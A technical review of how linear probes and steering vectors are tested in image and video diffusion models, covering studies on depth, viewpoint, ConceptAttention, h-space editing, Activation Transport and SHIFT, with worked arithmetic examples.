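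Another control replaces the activations with random vectors of the same length. *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) does this for the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It scores probes by mIoU, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Probes scored about 0.36 to 0.65 on real activations and about 0.08 on random vectors. The paper trained and tested these probes on the same sample, so the gap shows that the activations have structure but not that the probes generalize.

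Comparing a linear probe with a non-linear one, usually a small neural network, shows how much the linear probe misses. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) notes that a stronger probe may recover information that is present but not organized for a linear readout. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) made this comparison in two versions of one diffusion model and one version of another, all of which generate human movement from text. A fifth of the way through denoising, the probes predicted how well balanced the final movement would be. Linear probes reached an R² (the share of the variation they explain) of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.62. Using the better of a linear and a non-linear probe raised the scores only to 0.86, 0.77 and 0.70.

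A separate probe should also be trained on the noisy input, because the concept may already be easy to read there. In the first of these models, a linear probe on the input reached 0.38, against 0.84 for the best layer in the same comparison. The network made information about balance easier for a linear probe to read. Its activations can't contain more information about the result than the noisy input, the prompt and the timestep together, because they depend only on those.

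A probe on a layer should also be compared with what can be read from the model's output. Esmati and colleagues describe video models that "know more than they show", meaning that a concept can be read inside the network even when the output is wrong about it. Ghorbani looked for the same thing in movement models and mostly did not find it. At first the layers seemed to contain more information, since a linear probe on the denoiser's own clean estimate reached only 0.72. But after Ghorbani tuned both readouts equally and added physical quantities computed from the estimate, the estimate scored 0.89 and the layer 0.86, and using both was no better than using the estimate alone. The exception was how fast a jumping body would fall, for which adding a layer early in denoising raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43.

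If a probe passes these comparisons, the information can be read linearly at that layer and noise level, for inputs like those in the test. Later layers may not use that information, and one direction may not produce the intended change in every image.

### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Work on image generators starts with *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023). The paper examines whether Stable Diffusion, which learned from flat images with no depth information, represents which parts of a scene are near and which are far.

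They generated 1,000 images, each in 15 steps. One network, TRACER, marked the main object in each finished image, and another, MiDaS, estimated relative depth at every pixel. They then removed explicit and distorted images, images without depth, and images in which TRACER found no object. This left 246 images for training and 371 for testing.

They trained separate probes for each of the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps. In some of these layers, the activations form a 16 × 16 grid with 1,280 numbers per cell. The depth probe takes the dot product of each cell with the same 1,280 weights and enlarges the result to 512 × 512 pixels. The foreground probe works the same way but has two outputs, "object" and "background".

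The foreground score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and labelled objects divided by the sum of their areas. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 85, the score is 0.85. The depth score is the root mean squared error.

| What the probe reads | Foreground (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
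| Denoiser, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Denoiser with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Image autoencoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image autoencoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Probing the autoencoder, which compresses the images, roughly checks how much a linear probe can already read from the partly denoised input. At step 5, a linear probe can read almost nothing from that input, while probes on the denoiser already score close to their final values.

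The probes could outline the main object at step 2, when the decoded image still looked like noise. TRACER couldn't find the object in such images, and in one example MiDaS failed until step 11. This comparison favors the probes because each was trained at its own noise level, whereas TRACER and MiDaS are meant for ordinary images. A fairer comparison would use a readout trained on the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, which may already show a blurry layout by step 5. The study also has no non-linear probe, so we can't tell how much depth information the linear probes missed.

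To test whether the model uses what the probes read, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg tried to move the main object in each image. They shifted its mask by 90 to 120 pixels vertically and horizontally, then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the foreground probe predicted the shifted mask. They adjusted the activations during the first five steps, in the self-attention layers of the U-Net's second half, and kept the prompt and starting noise the same. The median Dice overlap between the objects in the new images and the shifted masks was 0.69. It was 0.46 for the original images, since a large object still overlaps its shifted mask. A similar edit to depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

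This is good evidence that the model uses these representations, but it doesn't show that a fixed vector would steer the model, because gradient descent found a different change for every image and position. The researchers also compared their edits only with making no edit, not with equally large edits in unrelated directions.

### Later probes of physics and viewpoint

*A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's features also carry information about shadows and about which objects support others, but are weaker on materials and on which objects hide others.

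Esmati and colleagues trained probes on three video diffusion transformers to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. On the best of the three, WAN-1.3B, the probes averaged 81%, against 71% for V-JEPA 2, a network built to learn representations of video. Linear probes on the models' compressed video input got 50%, the same as guessing, so they concluded that the signal emerges inside the transformer. Ghorbani showed that the compressed video already contained the signal. On one of the same benchmarks, linear probes given WAN's compressed video picked the possible clip from a pair 50 to 54% of the time. Adding the absolute size of the changes between frames raised this to 80%. A linear probe's failure on the input therefore doesn't prove that the input lacks the information.

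*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) provides the best comparison across architectures. It probes four diffusion models and four image encoders for the direction from which a camera views two spheres. The spheres' centres stay at the same pixels while the camera moves, so their position in the image doesn't reveal the viewing direction. The probe predicts the cosine and sine of the viewing angle. Random guessing would be off by 90° on average.

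| Model | Type | Error at best layer | Error at input | Error at best layer, unfamiliar camera positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | Diffusion transformer | 4.5° | 30.6° | 6.5° |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Diffusion transformer | 6.5° | 40.1° | 22.3° |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion transformer | 4.4° | 20.6° | 8.3° |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diffusion U-Net | 2.1° | 28.6° | 7.7° |
| DINOv2 | Image encoder | 2.6° | 20.0° | 6.8° |
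| MAE | Image encoder | 2.1° | 10.7° | 6.2° |
| CLIP | Image encoder | 2.6° | 16.2° | 8.0° |
| SigLIP | Image encoder | 3.0° | 19.3° | 7.5° |

The last column matters most because a low error at familiar camera positions could come from a few simple visual cues. A small network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows was off by 2.4° at familiar positions but by 63° at unfamiliar ones. The probes on seven of the eight models stayed below 9° at unfamiliar positions.

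Ding then tested whether PixArt-α uses the plane of activations that encodes the viewing angle. Erasing the variation in that plane at one block raised the error at the next block from 7° to 37°, so later blocks draw on it. But when Ding set the plane to an angle 90° or 180° away throughout generation, the view turned by at most 7°. The edit instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the floor. Ding attributes this to the edit reaching only the patches at the spheres, while the viewpoint depends on evidence spread over the floor, shadows and background. In contrast, the edits in the foreground experiment covered the whole image.

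### ConceptAttention

A probe needs labelled examples. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, locate concepts in an image without any, using a diffusion transformer's own weights. Their method applies to models with joint attention, such as Flux:

1. The user chooses a few one-word concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky". The T5 text encoder turns each one into a vector, the concept token.
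2. In each block, the weights that normally process the prompt give every concept token a query, a key and a value. Concept tokens attend to the image patches and to each other. The patches and the prompt ignore them, so the image doesn't change.
3. Attention produces an output vector o_c for each concept and o_x for each patch. The block updates the concept tokens as it would update prompt tokens and passes them on.
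4. The score of a concept at a patch is the dot product o_x · o_c. Softmax across the concepts turns the scores at each patch into shares.
5. The final map averages the shares over the last 10 of Flux's 18 blocks of this kind.

The usual alternative is a cross-attention map, which compares each patch's key with the word's query. These vectors are computed before attention mixes in information from elsewhere.

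Helbling and colleagues scored both kinds of map on photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, after adding noise up to timestep 500 of 1,000. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *AnchorDiff*, later repeated the comparison on Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. The scores are mIoU in percent:

| Model and test | ConceptAttention | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Flux, ImageNet photographs with one main object | 71.0 | 59.9 |
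| Flux, PascalVOC photographs with one class | 76.5 | 54.8 |
| Flux, PascalVOC photographs with several classes | 51.4 | 27.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, ImageNet photographs | 68.8 | 67.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, ImageNet photographs | 72.0 | 62.0 |

On Flux, the output vectors account for most of the improvement, since they outscore cross-attention 65.0 to 49.9 even without softmax. But on Stable Diffusion 3 the advantage nearly disappears, and the method also depends on extra background words to compete with the target. Without those words, its score falls from 68.8 to 54.7. Zhang and Zhang found that the maps also highlight objects similar to the target, such as a tomato when the target is an apple. On images with two or three similar-looking objects, the method scored only 38 to 40.

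*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites both the depth probes and ConceptAttention as evidence that diffusion models have "surprisingly linear internal representations". ConceptAttention is the weaker evidence. Each concept token attends to the image before the comparison, so o_c for "dog" differs between photographs, and the method's dot product does not use a fixed "dog" direction. A stricter test would compute o_c on some photographs and use it to find dogs in others. The concept token's starting vector also comes from T5, a language model, which may account for part of what the maps show.

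### Separable classes without a shared direction

Even if one fixed probe works on every image, the network may not represent the concept with a consistent direction. Suppose a network places a handwritten 2 at (0, 0, 0), a handwritten 3 at (1, 0, 0), two raised fingers at (0, 0, 5) and three raised fingers at (0, 1, 5). A probe that adds the first two numbers and checks whether the sum is above 0.5 classifies all four correctly. But going from two to three means adding (1, 0, 0) for digits and (0, 1, 0) for fingers, which are orthogonal directions. Adding the digit direction to two fingers gives (1, 0, 5), which the probe classifies as "three" even though the network places three fingers at (0, 1, 5).

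*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) looks for this pattern in 46 image encoders, none of which is a diffusion model. They are CLIP and SigLIP models, which learned to match images with text; DINO and masked-image models, which learned from images alone; and classifiers trained on labels. The study examines only each encoder's final output.

The researchers tested the change from two to three in four settings: handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each setting, they paired each image of two with a similar image of three and subtracted their activations. They measured the cosine between each difference and the average of the others, and checked whether it was higher than for random pairs. To compare settings, they measured the cosine between the average difference from one and the individual differences from another.

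Across ten concepts, a consistent direction appeared in 99.1% of the tests within a setting but only 52.2% of the tests between settings. Between settings, the rate was 99% for dog to horse, 47% for two to three and 18% for dry to wet. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that a horse keeps its shape in a photograph and a sketch, whereas three fingers and a handwritten 3 share no visual cue.

Training also affects whether a direction carries over between settings, which only requires doing better than chance. In a classifier, the direction from two to three failed to carry over in 8 of 12 pairs of settings, while in a CLIP model it carried over in all 12. Even in the CLIP model, the directions differed a lot between settings, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a setting.

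Ding found a similar case in diffusion models. In every model, a single plane encoded the viewing angle across all scenes of rendered spheres. No model had a shared plane for scanned household objects; each pair of objects had its own. A probe fitted to a single scene could still read the angle to within a few degrees at familiar camera positions. Probes can therefore succeed in every scene even when no single direction or plane works for all of them.

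### How this compares with language models

Linear probes work on diffusion models as well as language models. They succeed in U-Nets and diffusion transformers, on images, video and human movement, and in several cases they do far better than probes on the input. In Ghorbani's tests, non-linear probes did only slightly better than linear ones, so information about balance was mostly available in linear form.

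In both language models and diffusion models, a concept can be readable from the activations without the model using it. GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle but can't do weekday arithmetic. PixArt-α represents the viewing angle in a plane, but changing the activations in that plane doesn't turn the view.

However, studies of language models and diffusion models usually probe for different concepts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, trains probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at every layer of two small language models. The best-controlled diffusion results concern depth, viewpoint and motion, which researchers can measure or render exactly. An accurate depth probe is weak evidence that the same model has a linear representation of something like sentiment. Failures are also harder to interpret in diffusion models. New labels were enough to make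 the Othello probes work, but a failed probe on a denoiser may also need a different noise level.

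## Testing whether adding a fixed vector changes a concept

Probes only read activations, whereas steering changes them to see how the output changes. The foreground edits on Stable Diffusion also changed activations, but used a separate change for each image. Steering with a fixed vector tests the stronger claim that adding the same vector has the same effect on every image.

### The procedure

Researchers build the vector in several ways:

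- **Difference of means.** They average the activations for inputs with the concept and subtract the average for inputs without it.
- **Probe normal.** They train a linear probe and use its weights, which form a vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes.
- **Optimization.** They adjust a vector by gradient descent until the output matches a description. For images, the judge is usually CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into vectors that one can compare.
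- **Principal components.** They collect activations without labels, find the directions along which these vary most, and look at what each direction does to the output.

They then add the vector v at some strength s, so that h becomes h + s · v. One picture of a face that starts to smile is weak evidence, because the same vector may fail on other faces or change more than the smile. Four properties need separate scores:

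1. **Same effect on other inputs.** The test inputs should play no part in building the vector, and the score should count how many change in the right direction, since an average can hide failures.
2. **Effect proportional to strength.** Doubling s should roughly double the change, and a negative s should reverse it.
3. **Directions that add.** Adding the smile and glasses vectors together should produce both changes.
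4. **Little collateral change.** Attributes that have nothing to do with the concept should keep their scores, and the image should stay realistic.

A random vector of the same length is a good control, because any large enough change to the activations will alter the picture.

### How consistent is a direction?

Suppose we have activations for three people before and after they smile:

| Person | Before | After | Difference |
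|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| B | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |

The steering vector is the average difference, (2, 0). Its cosines with the three differences are 0.89, 1 and 0.89, which average 0.93. Adding it to A's first activation gives (3, 0), close to the true (3, 1).

If C's activation after smiling is (−3, 1) instead, its difference is (−2, 0) and the steering vector becomes (0.67, 0.33). The cosines are then 1, 0.89 and −0.89, which average only 0.33. The vector still moves A and B toward a smile, but it moves C away from one.

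*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this average cosine "directional agreement". Across its datasets, vectors with higher agreement had larger average effects and moved fewer examples the wrong way. The paper attributes unreliable steering mainly to the differences varying in direction, not in length.

Such failures are common in language models. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that every way of writing the training prompts it tested produced vectors that worked on average, but that 29 to 43% of test examples moved the wrong way. On the six hardest datasets, about half did. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the activations with and without the concept are well separated, and cites earlier evidence that success often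 depends more on the dataset than on the model. So if a vector fails in a diffusion model, the cause may be the examples used to build it rather than the architecture.

### Kwon and colleagues and h-space

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) looked for steering directions in diffusion models without changing the models' weights. Researchers already knew of such directions in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator.

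An obvious approach is to add a vector Δε to the predicted noise at every step. But DDIM uses the predicted noise twice, first to estimate the clean image and then to put some noise back, and the two effects nearly cancel:

change in x_(t−1) = [ √(1 − a_(t−1)) − √(a_(t−1)) · √(1 − a_t) / √(a_t) ] · Δε

With a_t = 0.5 and a_(t−1) = 0.505, the bracket is 0.704 − 0.711 = −0.007. Kwon and colleagues therefore edit only the clean estimate:

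x_(t−1) = √(a_(t−1)) · x̂_0(edited) + √(1 − a_(t−1)) · ε(unedited)

This leaves only the second term in the bracket, −0.711, so the same Δε has about 100 times as much effect on that step. The method is called Asyrp, for asymmetric reverse process. But the proof that the effects cancel covers only a single step, and small changes can add up over hundreds of steps.

Even with the asymmetric update, a Δε optimized on one photograph distorted others. Kwon and colleagues had more success in h-space. They add a vector Δh at the U-Net's central layer, run the rest of the network, and use the resulting noise prediction only for the clean estimate. In the model they diagram, the central layer is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers per cell, or 32,768 in all. When they tried the other layers, edits to the first six had hardly any visible effect, edits to those next to the centre were hard to tune, and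 edits further along caused severe artifacts.

To find Δh for "smiling", they compare two changes in CLIP's vectors, one from the original picture to the edited picture (ΔI) and the other from the text "face" to the text "smiling face" (ΔT). They minimize

1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

plus a penalty for changing the picture too much. The edit applies only while the image is still noisy, from timestep 1,000 down to 513 for a smile. Ordinary denoising follows, and below timestep 167 the sampler adds some fresh noise to improve fine detail.

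Kwon and colleagues claim that h-space has four properties:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Homogeneity | A smile vector optimized on one photograph also made other people smile |
| Linearity | Larger multiples gave bigger smiles, negative multiples had the opposite effect, and vectors for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" combined |
| Robustness | Random vectors as long as the smile vector left pictures realistic, while random changes to the predicted noise ruined them |
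| Consistency over timesteps | One vector, averaged over the timesteps of the edit, worked about as well as a separate vector for each |

They demonstrated their edits on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits, using three U-Net designs. The models take no text input, so the directions can't come from a text encoder inside the generator, although CLIP helped to find them.

The evidence for the four properties consists mostly of example pictures, and few of these use a fixed vector. In nearly all the experiments, a small extra network computes a new Δh from the current activation and timestep. Averaging Δh over 20 images, or over both images and timesteps, gave almost the same edits to ordinary attributes, with slight differences in details such as hair. The edits matched less closely for targets outside the training data, such as a Pixar character. Kwon and colleagues describe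 h-space as "roughly homogeneous".

They also asked 80 people to compare their edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. People preferred the h-space edits 95% of the time for smiling and sad faces, 77% for churches, and 63% for faces turned into Pixar characters or Neanderthals. The method edits well, but the extra network produced these edits, so we can conclude little from them about whether a fixed vector would be enough.

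Homogeneity was weaker on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. A single orange, a pile of oranges, a cut orange and a segment had different representations, so the researchers had to train the edit on similar-looking images. That model may therefore have several directions for "orange", one for each way an orange can look.

### Simpler ways to find directions

Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, found h-space directions without CLIP or an extra network. They also dropped the asymmetric update and used the edited noise prediction in both terms. On sample images, rescaling the vector gave edits very similar to Asyrp's. The asymmetric update therefore amplifies an edit but isn't necessary, and without it the network runs once per step instead of twice. The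 asymmetric update is still used, for example in *GeoNaviDiff* (2026).

The main model in these experiments generates celebrity faces. Haas and colleagues generated random faces, recorded the central activations at every timestep, and computed principal components for each timestep separately. Some of the resulting directions corresponded to pose, gender, age and smiling. Random vectors of the same length made only minor changes, and longer ones quickly degraded the image. This result is less favourable to the robustness claim than the examples in Kwon and colleagues' paper, where random vectors three times as long as the smile vector still gave realistic pictures.

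Principal components mostly capture changes to the whole face. To find smaller changes, Haas and colleagues looked for the vectors stretched most by J = ∂ε_θ/∂h, the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to the central activation. J would have about 6.4 billion entries for this model, but it doesn't need to be stored. One can start with a random vector, multiply it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescale it, and repeat. The vector gradually turns towards the direction with the largest effect on the predicted noise.

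This method produced directions that open and close the eyes or mouth and raise the eyebrows. Each direction came from a single image at a single timestep, but it had a similar effect on the other faces they show and worked when they added it at all timesteps. Chen and colleagues apply a related method to the noisy image instead of the central layer.

Haas and colleagues' third method was a difference of means. A separate classifier scored generated faces for attributes such as age and glasses, and the researchers subtracted the average activation of the lowest-scoring faces from that of the highest-scoring ones. A few labelled examples were enough to find a smile direction in h-space, but finding one in the starting noise took more than 200. The researchers could also add expression, pose, age and glasses vectors one after another to the same face.

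### Side effects and how to reduce them

Haas and colleagues measured collateral change for five directions. They edited 100 random faces with each one, repeated this ten times, and used CLIP to score the change in all five attributes:

| Direction added | Intended change | Largest unintended change | Intended, after correction | Largest unintended, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
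| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Before correction, the smile, glasses and hat directions each changed another attribute more than their own. Celebrities who wear glasses may tend to be older, for instance, so the difference of means would also include age. CLIP may have similar associations, so some of these side effects could come from the scoring.

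The correction removes from one direction the part that lies along another:

v_corrected = v − (v · u / ‖u‖²) · u

In the earlier example, the smile direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the age direction is u = (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their dot product is 0.96, so the corrected vector is v − 0.96u = (−0.168, 0.224, 0), or (−0.6, 0.8, 0) at length 1. Adding this vector doesn't change the age reading. But at length 1 its dot product with v is only 0.28, so raising the smile reading by the same amount takes 3.6 times as much of this vector as of v.

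After correction, every direction changed its own attribute most, although the "glasses" direction did so only narrowly. So the network represents these attributes separately enough to change one more than the others, but a plain difference of means may not find the right direction. The correction relies on the ordinary dot product, so the earlier caution about cosines also applies.

### Aligned faces make steering easier

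Much of the h-space evidence comes from photographs cropped so that every face has its eyes and mouth in nearly the same place. An h-space vector contains separate numbers for each cell of the grid, so a smile vector can change the cells where the mouth usually is. It may then work on every aligned photograph even if the network has no smile direction that applies wherever the mouth appears. One could test this by moving the face to one side of the picture and adding the same vector.

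Haas and colleagues repeated their two unsupervised methods, principal components and the Jacobian, on models trained on images of churches and bedrooms. The directions they found changed the images, but the changes were harder to interpret, which they attribute to the data being less structured than aligned faces. Kwon and colleagues edited images of churches and bedrooms successfully, but they used CLIP for guidance and an extra network to adapt the vector to each image.

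Few of these tests covered changes to a whole picture. Kwon and colleagues report that their method seldom changes the overall style or anything apart from the main object. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) later used h-space to guide artistic style in a generator that works on compressed images. The activations for different artists formed separate clusters at all four noise levels it shows. Style can therefore be read from h-space, but separate clusters alone don't prove that adding one vector would give any picture Van Gogh's style.

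### The same method on language and image models

Steering studies usually use different methods for language models and diffusion models. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method, Activation Transport, to both.

The method treats each number in an activation (each neuron) separately and replaces its value a with

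T(a) = ω · a + β

To find ω and β, the researchers record the neuron's values on two sets of inputs, such as prompts with and without "cyberpunk". They sort both lists, pair the values in order, and fit a straight line to the pairs. If a neuron has the values 1, 2 and 3 on plain prompts and 10, 12 and 14 on cyberpunk prompts, the line has ω = 2 and β = 8 and maps the first list exactly onto the second.

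If ω is fixed at 1, the method adds the difference between the two averages. This turns 1, 2 and 3 into 11, 12 and 13, which have the right average but too narrow a spread. Doing this for every neuron adds a fixed steering vector, the difference of means. Comparing the results with and without ω fixed at 1 shows how much is lost by assuming the change is the same for every input.

The researchers fit the layers in order, so that each map takes the changes in earlier layers into account. A strength λ between 0 and 1 then mixes the original and mapped values. On language models, the fixed vector lost very little:

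| Model and test | No steering | Fixed vector | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxic continuations (lower is better) | 4.17% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Llama 3 8B, toxic continuations (lower is better) | 5.80% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on TruthfulQA | 21.1% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, accuracy on TruthfulQA | 25.5% | 32.9% | 33.2% |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In these tests, steering lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by 0.5 to 1.8 points. When Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma 2 write about chosen concepts, the full map worked best at λ = 1, where typically 87% of sentences contained the concept. The fixed vector needed a strength of about 2.5, well above normal.

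They then applied the same method to SDXL, which has a U-Net, and FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer. They tested six styles, including anime, watercolour and cyberpunk, on 512 new captions. On SDXL, the full map at λ = 1 raised the share of images that CLIP recognized as having the style from about 12% to about 95%. The images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. On FLUX.1, too, the style was strongest at λ = 1.

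A fixed vector made from a probe's weights could also produce these styles, but it tended to exaggerate them and distort the content. Its best strength also differed between models, at 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX.1. It did worse at removing things. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when the prompt says there isn't one. The full map reduced this while preserving most of the picture, whereas the probe vector removed the elephant only at strengths that also destroyed the rest of the scene.

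These results are good evidence that steering works in both kinds of model, but they don't show that any particular layer has a style direction, because the method changed every normalization layer in SDXL's U-Net and the output of most blocks in FLUX.1. It also made the same change at every position in the image, which suits a style better than a local feature such as a smile.

### Steering without a central layer

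A diffusion transformer has no bottleneck like a U-Net's, so a researcher must choose where to add the vector. *TIDE* notes that most interpretability methods for diffusion models rely on the spatial feature maps of convolutional networks such as U-Nets, which a transformer's tokens don't directly provide. It uses a sparse autoencoder that adjusts for the noise level, so it doesn't test whether a single fixed vector is enough to change a concept.

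*FluxSpace* (2024) edits the outputs of the attention layers. It computes a layer's output with an editing prompt, such as one that mentions glasses, and again with an empty prompt. It then removes the part of the first output that lies along the second, as Haas and colleagues do, and adds the rest to the original output. A mask limits the change to relevant patches. The method edits faces precisely, but it recomputes the direction for each image and step, so, like classifier-free guidance, it can succeed even if the network has no fixed direction for the concept.

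Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) come closer to a fixed-vector test in *SHIFT*. They steer FLUX.1 through its text stream, the residual stream that carries the prompt tokens alongside the image. For a concept such as Snoopy, they write 20 pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without, and average the differences between the activations.

The researchers had to choose between changing what a block adds to the stream and changing the stream after the block. Suppose one number in the stream before the block is 1 without the concept and 3 with it, and the block adds 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. The final values are then 1.5 and 4. Correcting only the block's contribution gives 1 + 1 = 2, while adding the difference between the final values, 2.5, to 1.5 gives 4. Adding this difference works for any single pair, whether or not the representation is linear, so the test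 is whether the average difference works on new prompts.

Subtracting a fixed vector removed most of the nudity from a diffusion model's images. Konovalova and colleagues built the vector from 135 prompt pairs and subtracted it while the model processed 4,703 prompts from a benchmark for inappropriate images. Only one of these prompts contained the word "nudity". A detector found 612 exposed body parts without steering and 105 with it. The best rival method, which retrained the model, left 342. Steering hardly changed image quality on ordinary captions.

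The four properties are easier to judge from their attempts to remove Snoopy. The scores below measure how well CLIP matches the image to the prompt, so a lower score for Snoopy means more complete removal:

| Strength | Snoopy | Mickey Mouse | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 28.0 | 26.7 | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| 10 | 23.4 | 26.7 | 24.7 | 21.9 |
| 15 | 21.5 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 21.7 |
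| 20 | 18.7 | 26.5 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| 25 | 16.7 | 25.8 | 24.4 | 20.7 |

Snoopy faded fairly steadily as the strength rose, and the other subjects stayed recognizable, but their images still changed. The FID between the original and steered dog images rose from 28.7 at strength 10 to 41.1 at strength 25. Smaller features were harder to remove. At the highest strength tested, the share of images with glasses fell only from 93% to 52%, and the share with a smile from 72% to 47%.

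Konovalova and colleagues also made several departures from adding one fixed vector:

- Each token position and each block has its own vector. In a version that steers the attention outputs, using one average vector for all positions reduced the Snoopy score only to 22.8, compared with 15.9 for separate vectors at the same nominal strength.
- The strength depends on the input. It rises when a linear classifier is more confident that the concept is present and, in the main version, when the prompt is more similar to the concept. Some of the low collateral change therefore comes from steering unrelated prompts less or not at all.
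- After adding the vector, they rescale each token's activation to its original length.
- They also steer a separate summary of the prompt that comes from CLIP.

Removing seven kinds of harmful content at once reduced the share of inappropriate images from 41% to 14%. But each vector had its own strength, which depended on the input, so this isn't a clean test of whether directions add.

A single vector computed at the first denoising step worked about as well as a separate one for each step. Vectors from the fast four-step version of FLUX.1 also worked on the 28-step version, where they cut detections from 605 to 156, compared with 152 for that version's own vectors.

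The vector may exploit a direction that already existed in T5, the language model whose output starts the text stream. The training pairs differ only in whether the prompt names the concept. Linear classifiers could detect Snoopy perfectly after every block tested, including the first, where the image stream has had little chance to influence the text. The h-space experiments avoid this problem, but they used U-Nets, and mostly aligned faces.

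## Testing whether the path between two states is straight

A steering vector can turn a sunny sky into a stormy one without passing through the states in between. Halfway along, we would expect a few white clouds, but the image may show a faint storm instead. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, by Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), therefore distinguishes identifying a concept from traversing it. A concept is linearly identifiable if a linear probe can tell its states apart. It is linearly traversable if a straight line from one state to another passes through the states between them. Weekdays, which language models represent in a circle, are linearly identifiable but not linearly traversable.

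In diffusion models, moving activations along a straight line does sometimes seem to change the image gradually. Adding larger multiples of a smile vector in h-space gave bigger smiles, and Snoopy faded gradually as the steering strength rose. But researchers checked only the images in those tests. Butt and colleagues also recorded the activations a model produces when prompted for an intermediate state, and checked whether they lie on the line between the two end states.

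### The procedure

The test uses FLUX.1 and has five steps:

1. **Choose five ordered states.** For hair curliness these are "straight", "slightly wavy", "wavy", "curly" and "coily". Everything else in the prompt stays the same. The paper lists 22 such concepts, including beard length, moon phase and a caterpillar turning into a butterfly.
2. **Generate all five pictures from the same starting noise**, and repeat this for many starting noises.
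3. **Record what block 18 adds to the image stream.** This is the last block with separate weights for text and image. When the researchers removed its contribution from every patch, the pictures no longer showed the requested state, and later blocks didn't restore it.
4. **Fit a direction to the endpoints.** Average the activations for the first and last states over 700 starting noises, and subtract one average from the other.
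5. **Measure the intermediate states.** For the remaining starting noises, take the displacement from the first state to each later one and compute the share that lies off the endpoint direction. This share is the residual. It is 0 for a state exactly on the line and 1 for a displacement at right angles to it.

The residual was above 0.4 at every intermediate state of every concept, and typically above 0.7. Butt and colleagues conclude that at most 30% of the displacement to an intermediate state lies along the endpoint direction.

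That conclusion depends on whether the residual is a ratio of lengths or of squared lengths. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the parts on and off the line add up to the squared length of the whole. If 0.7 is a ratio of lengths, the part along the line has √(1 − 0.49) = 0.71 of the total length, not 0.30. If 0.7 is a ratio of squared lengths, the 30% figure is correct for squared length, and the part along the line has √0.30 = 0.55 of the total length. The paper calls the residual a "norm", which is a length, but corrects it by subtracting the "energy" of the noise, which is a squared length. It doesn't give the formula, so it is unclear which ratio it uses.

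### A high residual doesn't prove that the path is a curve

Some simple arrangements of five states show what the residual can and can't tell us. The calculations below use lengths.

When the states lie on a straight line, every residual is 0. Suppose instead that they are evenly spaced on a semicircle from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), with the middle state at (0, 1). The displacement from the first state to the middle one is (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Its component perpendicular to the line through the endpoints has length 1, so the residual is 1/1.41 = 0.71.

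Now suppose the states have no order and each has its own direction, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the first and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for the second. These points are the corners of a regular simplex, so they are all equally far apart. The displacement from the first state to the third is (−1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and from the first to the last is (−1, 0, 0, 0, 1). Both have length 1.41 and their dot product is 1, so their cosine is 0.5 and the residual is √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87.

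| Arrangement | Second state | Third state | Fourth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Semicircle | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Corners of a simplex | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

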